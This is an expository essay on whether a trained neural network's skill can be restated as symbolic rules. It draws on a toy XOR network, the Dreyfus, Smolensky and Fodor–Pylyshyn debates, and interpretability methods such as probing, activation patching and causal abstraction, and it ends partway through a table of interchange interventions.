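# Whether the competence of deep networks can be explained in symbolic terms

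## What is left to explain in a network we can already run?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple steps in sequence, with details learned from examples instead of written by a programmer. Such networks recognise faces, translate between languages, play Go and write software. Anyone who has a network's numbers can compute its output for any input, yet the people who trained it can seldom say what rules or causes make it so good at its task. Explaining its competence (what it can reliably do) in symbolic terms would mean restating that skill as rules, formulas or a program over variables that people can name. Doubts that this is possible are older than today's networks. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky both argued that such rules would miss at least part of what makes up a skill.

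### The parts of a network

The simplest kind of network takes a list of numbers x and returns an answer y. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, writes this as y = f(x; θ), where θ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers that distinguish networks of the same design. Most parameters are weights, which multiply the numbers passed from one unit to the next. The rest are biases, which a unit adds to the sum it receives. People often call all the parameters "the weights".

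The units are arranged in layers. Each unit in the first layer adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer, which does the same. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces any negative number with zero. Without a nonlinear function, extra layers would add nothing, because the whole stack could be reduced to a single weighted sum. The numbers that the units compute for a particular input are called activations, and they change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

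The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A computer runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error. It makes all those changes at once, then repeats the cycle many times. The procedure doesn't require any weight to mean anything, and nobody labels the units in the middle layers.

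Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer consists mainly of attention heads, which select earlier tokens and copy information from them, and an MLP layer, a small feedforward network that transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Each forward pass yields one token, which is added to the text before the next pass.

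### Formal, simulatable, interpretable

Three properties of a network are easy to confuse. A network is formal because its weights and design specify every operation. It is simulatable, as this report uses the word, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. It is interpretable only if a person can follow why it works. Every trained network is formal and simulatable, but very few are interpretable.

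Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, makes the same point from neuroscience. We can inspect all of a network's parameters and activities, and we know the exact function it computes. Anyone who still feels that something is missing must want something further, and whether a network counts as a black box depends on what they want.

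Much of the machine learning literature uses "simulatable" differently. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) uses it for a model whose every calculation a person could step through in reasonable time, given the input and the parameters. The sense used here requires only that a machine can do the calculations, so a language model with hundreds of billions of weights is simulatable in this sense but not in Lipton's. Lipton's sense is still current: *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable in this way. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured this kind of simulatability, at least roughly, by giving people multiple-choice questions about the output of a formula and counting the right answers.

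Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently understandable, which people who prefer rules to networks tend to overlook. A long enough rule list or a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) agrees that each rule may be simple while the full set is too large for anyone to work out the decision in their head. Lipton also noticed that a tree can be huge even though the path any one input takes through it is short. A person could then check each decision without understanding the tree as a whole.

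### A network of three lines

Even a model that passes Lipton's test can leave its reader in the dark. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The network has the form of a standard teaching example, with biases of 0 and −1 on its two hidden units. Cinar and Gaussier (2017) reproduce the example from the same textbook in their lecture slides. The network behaves as follows on six inputs.

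| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If 1 means "on" and 0 means "off", the first four rows have a short description: y is 1 when exactly one input is on. Logicians call this function exclusive or. The three equations do not contain the words "on" or "exactly one", and a reader could compute every row correctly without noticing the pattern.

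So the weights are already a program, and the three lines would run in any programming language with hardly a change. But saying so doesn't help a reader who already had the program and lacked the pattern. With three lines, the pattern takes a minute to find. For a large model, Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that one could in principle write out the whole system as a giant composite function, but that this would explain nothing about its behaviour in a given context. They call it the re-description fallacy to think that saying a model multiplies matrices or predicts the next token settles what it does.

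A trained network is already a program, and the remaining work is to understand it. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the network's weights to a compiled binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. He compares the network's architecture to the processor and its activations to memory. To understand a binary, an engineer has to work out which stretches of memory belong together and what each one holds, because a line such as y = x + 5 means nothing to someone who does not know what x and y are. Researchers have begun to recover readable code from some trained transformers, as in Neuroexplicit's *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026).

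### Four demands on an explanation

A successful explanation should be faithful, meaning that it matches the network's internal computation as well as its output. It should specify the range of inputs for which it is meant to hold. It should also use variables that people can name and be short enough for people to manage.

The tiny network shows why a faithful explanation has to match a network's internal steps as well as its outputs. On one account of the first four rows, the network counts the inputs that are on, then subtracts two if both are on. That fits the hidden units, since h1 is the count and h2 is 1 only when both inputs are on. On a second account, the network checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are, and outputs 1 if the first holds and the second does not. Both accounts give the same outputs. But the second account's first step has only two possible results,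 while h1 can be 0, 1 or 2. We could make the second account fit by reading every positive number as "yes", but the output depends on whether h1 is 1 or 2, and the account leaves that out.

In the fifth row, the inputs are (0.6, 0.6) and the network outputs 0.8. The rule about exactly one input being on doesn't apply here, because neither input is on or off. A formula can cover all real numbers. If s is x1 + x2, the output is 0 when s is below 0, s when s is between 0 and 1, and 2 − s when s is above 1. This formula is short and exact everywhere, but it no longer mentions "on" and "off", so it leaves out the reason anyone would have wanted the network. A third option is to say that the output is high when the inputs add up to about 1. This is brief and covers every case, but it doesn't predict the output's numerical value.

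In a network this small, meeting one demand barely compromises the others, but the conflict grows quickly with size. Each combination of active and inactive ReLU units has its own linear formula, and this network has three such combinations (h2 is never active unless h1 is). A network with 100 hidden units can have up to 2^100, or about 10^30. An exact account that listed them all would be useless to a reader, so an account of manageable length must narrow the range, tolerate some error, or use variables that cover many cases at once.

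Olah hopes to make networks understandable by finding good variables. A programmer can understand code that accepts a practically unlimited number of inputs because the code is far shorter than a list of what it does on each. He does not promise that the explanation of a network will be short by everyday standards, and he expects finding it to be at least as hard as taking apart a large and complicated program. Thompson reports a stricter limit from Lillicrap and Kording, who hold that any meaningful understanding of a network must fit into an amount of information that a person can take in, such as a textbook. Thompson is wary of requiring this, because the true account may be complicated and always preferring simple ones could lead scientists away from it. An account that baffles one group of scientists may also become intelligible to the next. I think Thompson is right that the true account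 may be complicated, but it can't explain the network to anyone until someone can take it in.

Another way to shorten an explanation is to explain less at a time. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* uses the example of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and one narrow fact about its behaviour, that the words "happy" and "smile" are correlated. The simple hope is that explaining this fact involves far fewer parameters than the model has.

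Naming a network's features can also conflict with describing them faithfully. A feature is roughly a unit of meaning inside a network, and the easy definition is a property of the input that people can articulate. Olah finds that definition unsatisfactory because it rules out features that humans do not understand. He prefers a fuzzier one, in which features are the independent units that a network's representation can be decomposed into. A network may use categories that no language has words for, and an account restricted to familiar words would then describe it wrongly. Training a network to be readable from the start also takes more computing power. A contributor to the forum discussion *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* estimates that useful levels of sparsity, a constraint meant to make the network use fewer parts, make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient in its use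 of computing power. That is one person's estimate, but it suggests why developers rarely train networks this way.

### Symbolic and causal accounts

A description of inputs and outputs records only what a system does. The first four rows of the table, without the columns for h1 and h2, are such a description. Tests of language models often provide nothing more, and Millière and Buckner give a case where the results misled. Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories that test whether a reader can track another person's false belief. Ullman then made minor changes to the stories that kept the required inference the same, and performance fell markedly. The first scores could have come from an ability to reason about beliefs or from patterns memorised from published versions of the test.

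A causal account names the internal parts that produce a behaviour and predicts what happens when someone changes them. Millière and Buckner use a definition from the philosophy of science, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. In the tiny network, h2 causes the drop at (1, 1), because holding h2 at zero would leave the output at 2.

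A symbolic account states the computation as rules or formulas over nameable variables. A causal claim such as "Unit 4,017 lowers the output whenever unit 88 is active" may be true of some large network and still tell a reader almost nothing about the task. A symbolic account can also match a network's outputs on some inputs without describing how the network produces them. The formula "y is the difference between the inputs, ignoring the sign" gets the first four rows right, but no part of the tiny network computes a difference, and at (0.6, 0.6) the formula gives 0 where the network gives 0.8. People who ask how a network does something usually want an account that is both causal and symbolic, with named variables that correspond to the parts that produce the output.

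An explanation of a network need not explain the phenomenon the network predicts. Beisbart (2025) argues in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that a network gives people an explanatory understanding of a phenomenon only if it contains an explanation of that phenomenon, and that scientists typically do not know whether it does.

### What happens when the labels come off

John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) argues that systems built from logic or probabilities are no easier to interpret than neural networks. His example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram looks clear because its parts are labelled, but the equations don't depend on the labels. The same equations could describe how room temperature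 and exercise affect someone's sleep. If "season" and "sprinkler" were replaced with random strings, the model would compute exactly what it did before, but a reader would no longer know what it was about. For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting the symbols inside a model to things in the world, which is as hard for an unlabelled diagram as for an unlabelled network. He even thinks networks are luckily ahead, because they at least come without labels that make a model seem understood.

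The worry goes back to symbolic AI. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about researchers who name the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He said they should call it "G0034" instead and see whether they can still persuade anyone that the program understands. *Truly Part of You*, from the Sequences, recalls another of his examples, a program that stored the statement that happiness is a state of mind. If "state of mind" is renamed G1073, the program seems to know much less.

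A label can also be wrong even when everyone trusts it. If we label h2 in the tiny network "both inputs are on", the label is accurate when each input is 0 or 1. But h2 is also 1 at (2, 0), where one input is off. In Lipton's example from ordinary statistics, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity.

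The best reply to Wentworth is about size. Suppose a problem needs far fewer unlabelled parameters as a probabilistic program than as a neural network. If the program has 5 and the network has 5,000, the program is plainly easier to understand, and Wentworth's title is wrong. If the program has a trillion and the network has a quadrillion, a person can understand neither. The reviewer who made this point proposed a milder title, to the effect that logical and probabilistic systems can be inscrutable messes too.

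Other commenters defended the labels. When people build a model by hand, somebody decides what each node stands for and how it connects to the data, so the label reflects a real decision. Structure is also informative, since a reader who recognizes a known inference procedure in a system learns a lot about it even if the nodes have no names. One commenter cited a game engine and an epidemic simulator as large symbolic models that people manage, though no single person understands all of either. Wentworth answered that labels can also mislead in large programs written by people, since many ordinary bugs arise when a variable no longer holds what its name describes. He added that a hand-built model is the wrong comparison, because a symbolic system that matched deep learning would have to learn most of its structure from data, and then nobody would have chosen the nodes.

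I find him persuasive on that last point, but the reply about size still holds, because fewer parts are easier to name, whoever or whatever put them there. A newer reply, *A new approach to interpretability* (2026), relies on a checkable match in behaviour between a symbolic source program and the network compiled from it, rather than on labels. Its author concedes that the argument for why this matters goes beyond what the project has demonstrated. If the match holds, it would be evidence that the program is faithful to the network, but somebody would still have to find out what the program's variables stand for.

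## Why was skill thought to lie beyond rules?

The variables in early AI programs were readable because programmers had chosen them. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote several of those programs in the 1950s, came to think that minds work in much the same way. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system holds patterns that can stand for things, combines them into expressions, and can create, copy, change and destroy those expressions. According to the hypothesis, such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. This means that anything intelligent will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and that any large enough system of this kind can be organised to behave intelligently. Newell and Simon offered this as a claim that evidence could overturn.

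The hypothesis does not specify what the symbols stand for. In practice, programmers chose symbols for the concepts used in the task, so a chess program had symbols for pieces and squares, and a diagnostic program had symbols for symptoms and diseases. If human expertise works the same way, an expert's skill consists of rules stated in the expert's own concepts, and someone should be able to write those rules down.

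### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, had already described skills that people have but cannot put into words. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he worked out how cyclists stay upright. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and for a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of the turn is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists don't know this rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi concluded more generally that people know more than they can tell.

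Polanyi found a one-sentence rule for balancing a bicycle, though the cyclist has no access to it. The example therefore doesn't show that skill lacks rules.

Hubert Dreyfus went further in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI researchers tended to assume that people who act intelligently without consciously following rules must be following them unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that a rule can describe behaviour without producing it, just as equations describe the orbits of planets that don't solve them. He also doubted that the required rules exist. If deciding when a rule applies always took another rule, he argued, the chain would never end, so at some point a person must simply see what the situation calls for. He thought the relevance of a fact also depends on the situation, so skill can't be built up from facts that mean the same everywhere. Dreyfus accepted that the brain obeys physical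 laws, but he didn't count equations about its electrical and chemical states as the rules of a skill, because they would not mention chess or illness.

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how learners leave rules behind as they pass through five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. A novice driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has named. An advanced beginner also listens to the sound of the engine, which no instructor can define exactly. Competent drivers choose a goal and plan how to reach it. Proficient drivers see at once what kind of situation they are in but still have to decide what to do, while experts usually just respond. In one demonstration, the chess master Julio Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move, while adding up numbers that he heard at about one per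 second.

The demonstration involved only one player, and the arithmetic would have occupied only his conscious attention, so it can't rule out unconscious rules. The brothers also argued that expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists had supplied, gave disappointing results because experts who are pressed for rules fall back on the ones they learned as beginners and no longer use.

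Simon had a different explanation for why experts can't say how they reach their answers. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), he and William Chase showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master replaced far more pieces than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but not when the pieces were placed at random. Masters evidently remember familiar groups of pieces rather than having better memories in general. From a computer simulation, Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such groups. Simon later wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". The position supplies a cue, the cue retrieves what the player has stored with it, and the player is aware only of the answer.

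Simon held that an expert's intuition can still consist of rules, each pairing a pattern with a move to consider, but that there are far too many for anyone to recite. The Dreyfuses agreed that experts recognise situations, but denied that they do so by checking a list of features. The memory experiments couldn't settle this, because they show that masters know patterns but not how the brain stores them.

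### A rule interpreter and an intuitive processor

By the mid-1980s, small networks were learning tasks without being given rules by their designers. Researchers who used such networks to model the mind called themselves connectionists. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, worked out in detail what this approach implied about the role of rules in the mind. He divided the mind into a conscious rule interpreter and an intuitive processor, much as later two-process psychology separates deliberate from automatic thought.

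The conscious rule interpreter carries out verbal instructions one step at a time. Smolensky thinks that rules suit it because a culture needs knowledge that many people can get at, that different people can apply with the same result, and that a novice can use without experience of the task. The intuitive processor handles perception, practised movement, fluent speech and the hunches of people who are good at solving problems or playing games. These skills belong to individuals, aren't fully reliable and depend on long practice, so there is no reason to expect them to take the form of rules.

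Researchers in symbolic AI had assumed that the intuitive processor also applies rules, though unconsciously, and that those rules use the same concepts as conscious thought. Smolensky rejects both assumptions but doesn't claim to refute them. He reports that programs built on them had proved too brittle to model human expertise, and that writing down common sense as rules looked impractical. He calls the alternative a hunch, and in 1988 he thought a substantial test of it was at least a decade away.

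His alternative offers a possible mechanism for the expertise the Dreyfuses described. Smolensky (1987), in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, imagines a network that can process language and has stored some rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". Each rule is a pattern of activity. When the condition arises, part of the pattern is present, and the network's memory fills in the rest. The network then carries out the instruction. Each time, ordinary training also strengthens the direct connections between the situation and the right response. After enough practice, those connections produce the answer before the slower process has retrieved the first rule. The network then relies on its adjusted weights instead of the rule, much as the Dreyfuses said experts stop using rules. Smolensky was sketching a future system and admitted that nobody could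 yet build one.

Smolensky also held that a network represents each concept of conscious thought as a pattern of activity over many units, and that each unit takes part in many patterns. A single unit responds to something finer than a concept, so he says that units belong to a subconceptual level. In a network that Rumelhart and McClelland trained to produce the past tense of English verbs, the word "go" was a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". A concept's pattern also changes with context. If we take a network's representation of a cup with coffee and subtract its representation of a cup without coffee, the remainder includes hot liquid and a burnt smell, but also brown liquid touching porcelain. Doing the same with a can of coffee leaves a different remainder. The two remainders are similar, but neither is a fixed symbol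 for coffee that stays the same in every context.

### Rules as approximations

Smolensky concludes that an account of the intuitive processor can be complete, formal and precise only below the level of concepts. An account that uses the concepts of the task must leave something out, use loose qualitative terms, or accept some error.

He illustrates this with a network that he and Riley built to answer questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as how the voltages change if a resistance is increased. Some units record whether each quantity has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Others stand for combinations of changes that the laws of circuits allow, such as a steady current with a higher resistance and a higher voltage. The connections between the two groups act as soft constraints. Each one pushes the network towards a lawful combination but can be outweighed by the others. Harmony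 measures how well a state of the network satisfies all the constraints, and the network searches, partly at random, for the state with the highest harmony.

Given a well-posed problem and unlimited time, the network provably finds the right answer. Ohm's law and the other circuit laws then describe its competence exactly, though no single part of the network contains any of those laws. If it has too little time, or the question contains contradictory facts, the network may break Ohm's law, but it still gives a sensible answer that satisfies as many constraints as it can. Smolensky compares the relationship between networks and symbolic models to that between quantum and classical mechanics. He calls the circuit network a "quantum" system that appears "Newtonian" under the proper conditions. Physicists can specify where classical mechanics works and why, and he wants a theory of networks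 to do the same for rules.

The circuit is a convenient example because the network's designers built in the expertise and the physical laws were already known. Smolensky's other example has no such laws. Rumelhart, Smolensky and two colleagues asked people to describe imaginary rooms using 40 features, then set a network's connections from the statistics of the answers. Given a room with a ceiling and an oven, the network inferred a coffee cup and no fireplace. No unit stood for a kitchen or a bathroom. The typical bathroom was a peak in harmony, a combination of features that fitted together better than similar combinations. Smolensky says that the network behaves as though it had a concept of a bathroom, and that this description is useful but only approximate. Most learned skills probably resemble the room example more than the circuit, since we know of no equivalent of Ohm's law for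 recognising a face.

One of the commentaries printed alongside his article pointed out that the claim changes strength. In its careful form, exact descriptions are "generally tractable" only at the level of units, which is a claim about difficulty. In summary, it becomes the claim that the intuitive processor "does not admit" an exact description in concepts, which rules one out in principle. The commentary argued that if someone fixes which patterns count as which concepts, a computer can run the units and report the concepts at every moment, as precisely as anyone likes. This is correct, but the result is only a simulation of the units with concept labels attached. It provides no laws for the concept "bathroom" itself, and finding out which concept comes next still requires computing all the units. The objection therefore refutes the claim that no precise description is possible, but it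 doesn't supply one that a person could use in place of the network.

The same commentary asked why the units should count as exact, when by Smolensky's reasoning they might only approximate neurons. This is a fair question about a model of the brain, but it doesn't arise when people want to understand a trained network for its own sake, because the network's computation consists entirely of its weights and activations.

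Antony and Levine raised a harder problem in their commentary. A symbolic theory explains behaviour in terms of structured symbols and operations on them. If a network contains no such structure, the theory can be approximately right only about inputs and outputs, and its explanation of why they go together is false. If the structure does help to produce the behaviour, Antony and Levine argue, the network just implements the symbolic theory. This seems to overlook theories that explain things without being exactly true, as classical mechanics does when it is used to explain why a bridge stands. But they are right that an approximate account must be at least partly true of the internal workings. In the previous section, the rule about the difference between two inputs fitted the first four rows of the three-line network but didn't describe how the network worked.

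The Dreyfuses also wrote a commentary. At first, they were shocked by what looked like a defence of symbols on two levels, with ordinary concepts above and smaller ones below. On a second reading, they decided that Smolensky agreed with them. In their view, a hidden unit at a given level of activity represents the set of all inputs that produce that level. To represent a context-free feature, the unit would have to reach that level regardless of at least some of the other inputs. In the three-line network, h2 equals 1 whenever the two inputs add up to 2, which neither input determines alone. So h2 has a definite meaning but doesn't represent a context-free feature. A network full of such units would be exact and interpretable in principle, yet contain none of the building blocks that symbolic AI had hoped to find.

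### John loves the girl

The most influential attack on this position also appeared in 1988. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. English speakers who understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". By contrast, someone who learned English from a huge phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, because each entry would be a separate fact. The obvious explanation for why speakers understand both is that they build them from the same parts according to the same grammar. Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same reasoning to thoughts and conclude that mental representations have parts and a syntax. Networks, as they describe them, have nodes that activate one another but no representations made of parts.

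Their argument also weakens the older case against rules. They point out that symbolic theories need explicit data structures but not explicit rules. An ordinary computer can have its whole program wired in and operate on symbols without consulting instructions. If minds work this way, the Dreyfuses could be right that experts don't consult rules, and symbolic theory could still be true. Soft and graded behaviour doesn't refute it either, because rigid rules can produce such behaviour when many fire at once or when their inputs are noisy.

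Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that the brain may be a network. They argue that a network can implement a symbol system, as the circuits of a digital computer do, and that the explanation of thought would then remain symbolic. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) presents this as a dilemma for connectionists. Their theory is inadequate if their networks can't explain systematicity, and it isn't an alternative to the symbolic account if the networks explain it by implementing symbols.

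Smolensky answered that a network can have structured representations without storing symbols in separate places. In 1990 he worked out a method that assigns one vector to each word and another to each role in the sentence, such as lover or loved. The method multiplies every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector, which produces a grid for each word, and then adds the grids together. For example, John could be (1, 1), the girl (1, −1), the lover's role (0.6, 0.8) and the loved one's role (0.8, −0.6). We can leave out the verb because it is the same in both sentences.

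| Thought | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John loves the girl | 1.4, 0.2 | −0.2, 1.4 |
| The girl loves John | 1.4, 0.2 | 0.2, −1.4 |

No single number in a grid stands for John or the girl. But multiplying the first grid by the lover's role recovers John exactly, since 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1 and −0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1. The same method encodes both thoughts, so a network that uses it can be systematic.

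Fodor and McLaughlin objected in 1990 that John's vector isn't present in the grid, and that something absent can't cause anything. But a later layer can recover the vector by multiplication and act on it, so the structure can have effects even though it has no location of its own. Whether this counts as implementing symbols depends on how strictly one defines a symbol. Several other connectionists offered models, and *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) observed that it had generally been unclear whether any of them met the challenge.

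Language models now handle both sentences about John and the girl, although nobody built a grammar into them. It is no longer in doubt that networks can behave systematically, at least for simple sentences, but we can't tell from behaviour alone whether training has produced something like symbols inside them.

### Verbs, new facts and beliefs

Alan Prince and Steven Pinker argued in their commentary on Smolensky that subsymbols aren't much use outside a system that processes symbols. Linguists had long broken words down into fine features of sound, but within structures such as stems and suffixes. The dispute centred on the past-tense network. Young children often say "went", then start saying "goed", and later return to "went". The traditional explanation is that they have learned a rule, "add -ed", and apply it too widely. Smolensky explained the pattern without a rule. A small child knows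 mostly irregular verbs, and the connections that produce "went" work well among them. When many regular verbs arrive, strong new connections push towards -ed, and the old ones no longer produce "went" reliably until further practice adjusts them. In a longer critique the same year, Pinker and Prince pointed out that "ring" and "wring" sound alike but have the past tenses "rang" and "wrung". A network that receives only the sound can't tell them apart, so it needs something that stands for the word itself. Smolensky had conceded in his article that connectionists borrowed their features from existing linguistic theory and would depend on it for some time.

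The logician and AI pioneer John McCarthy complained in his commentary that the networks of the time dealt only in properties of one fixed object, whereas human knowledge is full of relations between many objects. He also wanted a system to be able to take in a new fact without being rebuilt, which he called elaboration tolerance. Smolensky had partly conceded such limits too, since he thought it far from clear that networks could match the power of symbolic computation on high-level tasks. That doubt now looks dated, but elaboration tolerance is still a good reason to want a symbolic account, because a person can correct one line of a program far more easily than one belief spread over a network's weights.

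Stephen Stich argued, more radically, that if connectionism of Smolensky's kind is right, there may be nothing in the head that corresponds to the beliefs and desires people cite to explain one another. Smolensky rejects this inference in his article. He says a successful lower-level theory usually enriches the higher-level one and explains where it fails. He expects linguists to keep stating laws in words even if a speaker's knowledge is best described as a mass of connection strengths.

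### Three theses about restatement

A trained network that plays or translates well is a formal system with a high degree of skill. Its existence refutes the view that such skill cannot be formal, along with much of what Dreyfus's title implied about the limits of computers. His claim about rules is more defensible. A description of the network's weights contains no terms for pieces, words or symptoms, just as a description of the brain's physics contains none. The fact that the network runs on a digital computer is not enough to support Newell and Simon's hypothesis because, as Smolensky points out, the symbols in such a program stand for weights and activations, not the concepts of the task. Nobody has read rules off the weights, but that doesn't prove that none are there.

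Three claims about what people might find inside a deep network are easy to confuse. The first is exact restatement, the claim that the network's skill can be described completely and precisely in concepts people already use for the task. Researchers in symbolic AI expected this to be true of human experts' skill, and it is true of the circuit network's skill when the problem is well posed and time is unlimited.

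Approximate restatement is the weaker claim that familiar concepts give an account that is accurate over some range of inputs or within some margin of error, and that describes at least part of what happens inside the network. Smolensky held this view of rules. Anyone who defends it for a particular network has to say how large the error is and where the account stops being accurate, because otherwise no evidence could show the claim to be false.

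Restatement only in new concepts is the claim that an accurate account exists, but people would first have to discover and learn its variables. The context-bound units that the Dreyfuses described would lead to an account of this sort. This claim is compatible with approximate restatement, since familiar concepts might describe a network roughly while unfamiliar ones describe it well, but not with exact restatement of the same skill. All three claims could also be false of a network, if nothing much shorter than its weights predicts what it does.

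## How can a symbolic account of a network be tested?

A better test of a symbolic account has to involve the network's activations, because comparing outputs isn't enough to measure the account's error. The rule about the difference between two inputs showed this for the three-line network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the available methods into observation, which leaves the network unchanged, and intervention, which changes part of it to see the effect.

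### Reading activations with a probe

Researchers often observe a network with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the network's activations. They save one layer's activations for many inputs, label each input with the property (such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural), and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property.

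The network may still make no use of that information. In the three-line network, a probe could tell without error from h1 alone whether both inputs are on, because h1 is then 2 and otherwise 0 or 1. But the drop in the output at (1, 1) comes from h2, not h1. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a more extreme case in *Parasite Features*. They add one neuron to a language model, with a value of −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original. A probe could read gender perfectly from the new neuron, but the result would reveal nothing about how the model writes.

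A powerful probe may also compute a property itself rather than find it already represented in the network. A good enough classifier can tell from a photograph's pixels whether it shows a cat, but nobody would conclude that the pixels represent cats. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same probe on arbitrary labels to see how well it can memorise them. This helps to catch probes that are too flexible, but it can't show that the network uses what the probe finds.

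### From ablation to the interchange intervention

The simplest intervention is ablation. A researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites one part's activation with zero or with its average value, and lets the forward pass continue. For example, holding h2 at zero in the three-line network removes the drop at (1, 1) but changes nothing at (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0), so h2 affects the output only when both inputs are on.

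Ablation can make a part look more or less important than it is. It can put the network into a state that no input produces, as it does here, since h1 is never 2 while h2 is 0. Some of the damage may then come from the unusual state rather than from the loss of the part. In a large model, other parts may compensate for the missing one, so that an important part looks dispensable.

Activation patching replaces a part's activation with a more natural value, taken from another run of the same network. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and saves the activation of the part being studied. The researcher then runs the network on a different input, the base, replaces that part's activation with the saved one, and lets the run finish. The output shows what the network does when that part behaves as if the input were the source, while everything before and beside it still responds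 to the base.

Patching can test a symbolic account if the researcher makes the same swap in the account and compares the results. This is called an interchange intervention. In the earlier account of the three-line network, h1 records whether at least one input is on (OR), h2 records whether both are (AND), and the output is "OR and not AND". Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). In the source run, h2 is 1. In the base run, h1 is 1, and replacing h2's usual value of 0 with 1 makes the output 1 − 2·1 = −1. In the account, the swap keeps OR from the base and takes AND from the source. Both are true, so "OR and not AND" is false, and the account predicts 0 rather than −1.

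Whether −1 agrees with 0 depends on how the network's output is supposed to be read.

### Passing the test

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a precise definition of agreement. They treat the network L and the account H as causal models, each with variables and a rule that computes every variable from others. One map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the account. A second map, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the account. The account is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

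τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L_i is the network after the intervention. We can change the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the change and run the symbolic account with it. Both procedures must give the same result.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation doesn't specify where in the network each variable of the account is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, gives each variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups, and may leave some neurons unused. There are several more versions, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that many of them are special cases of a single definition.

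Trained networks seldom pass perfectly, so researchers report the share of swaps on which network and account agree. This is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For n pairs of a base b and a source s,

IIA = (1/n) · Σ 1[ τ(N(b; h ← h(s))) = A(b; v ← v(s)) ]

N(b; h ← h(s)) is the network's output on the base input b when part h is set to its value on the source input s. A(b; v ← v(s)) is the account's output on b when v, which corresponds to h, is set to its value on s. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't.

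The three-line network has four possible on/off inputs, which make 16 pairs of base and source, and two units to swap, so there are 32 possible interventions. The table shows five of them, with the predictions of two accounts. The last column is for the earlier counting account, in which h1 is the sum of the inputs and h2 is the carry.

| Base | Source | Unit swapped | Network's y | y cut at 0.5 | "OR and not AND" | Sum minus twice the carry |
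|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | h2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | h2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | h1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | h1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | h1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

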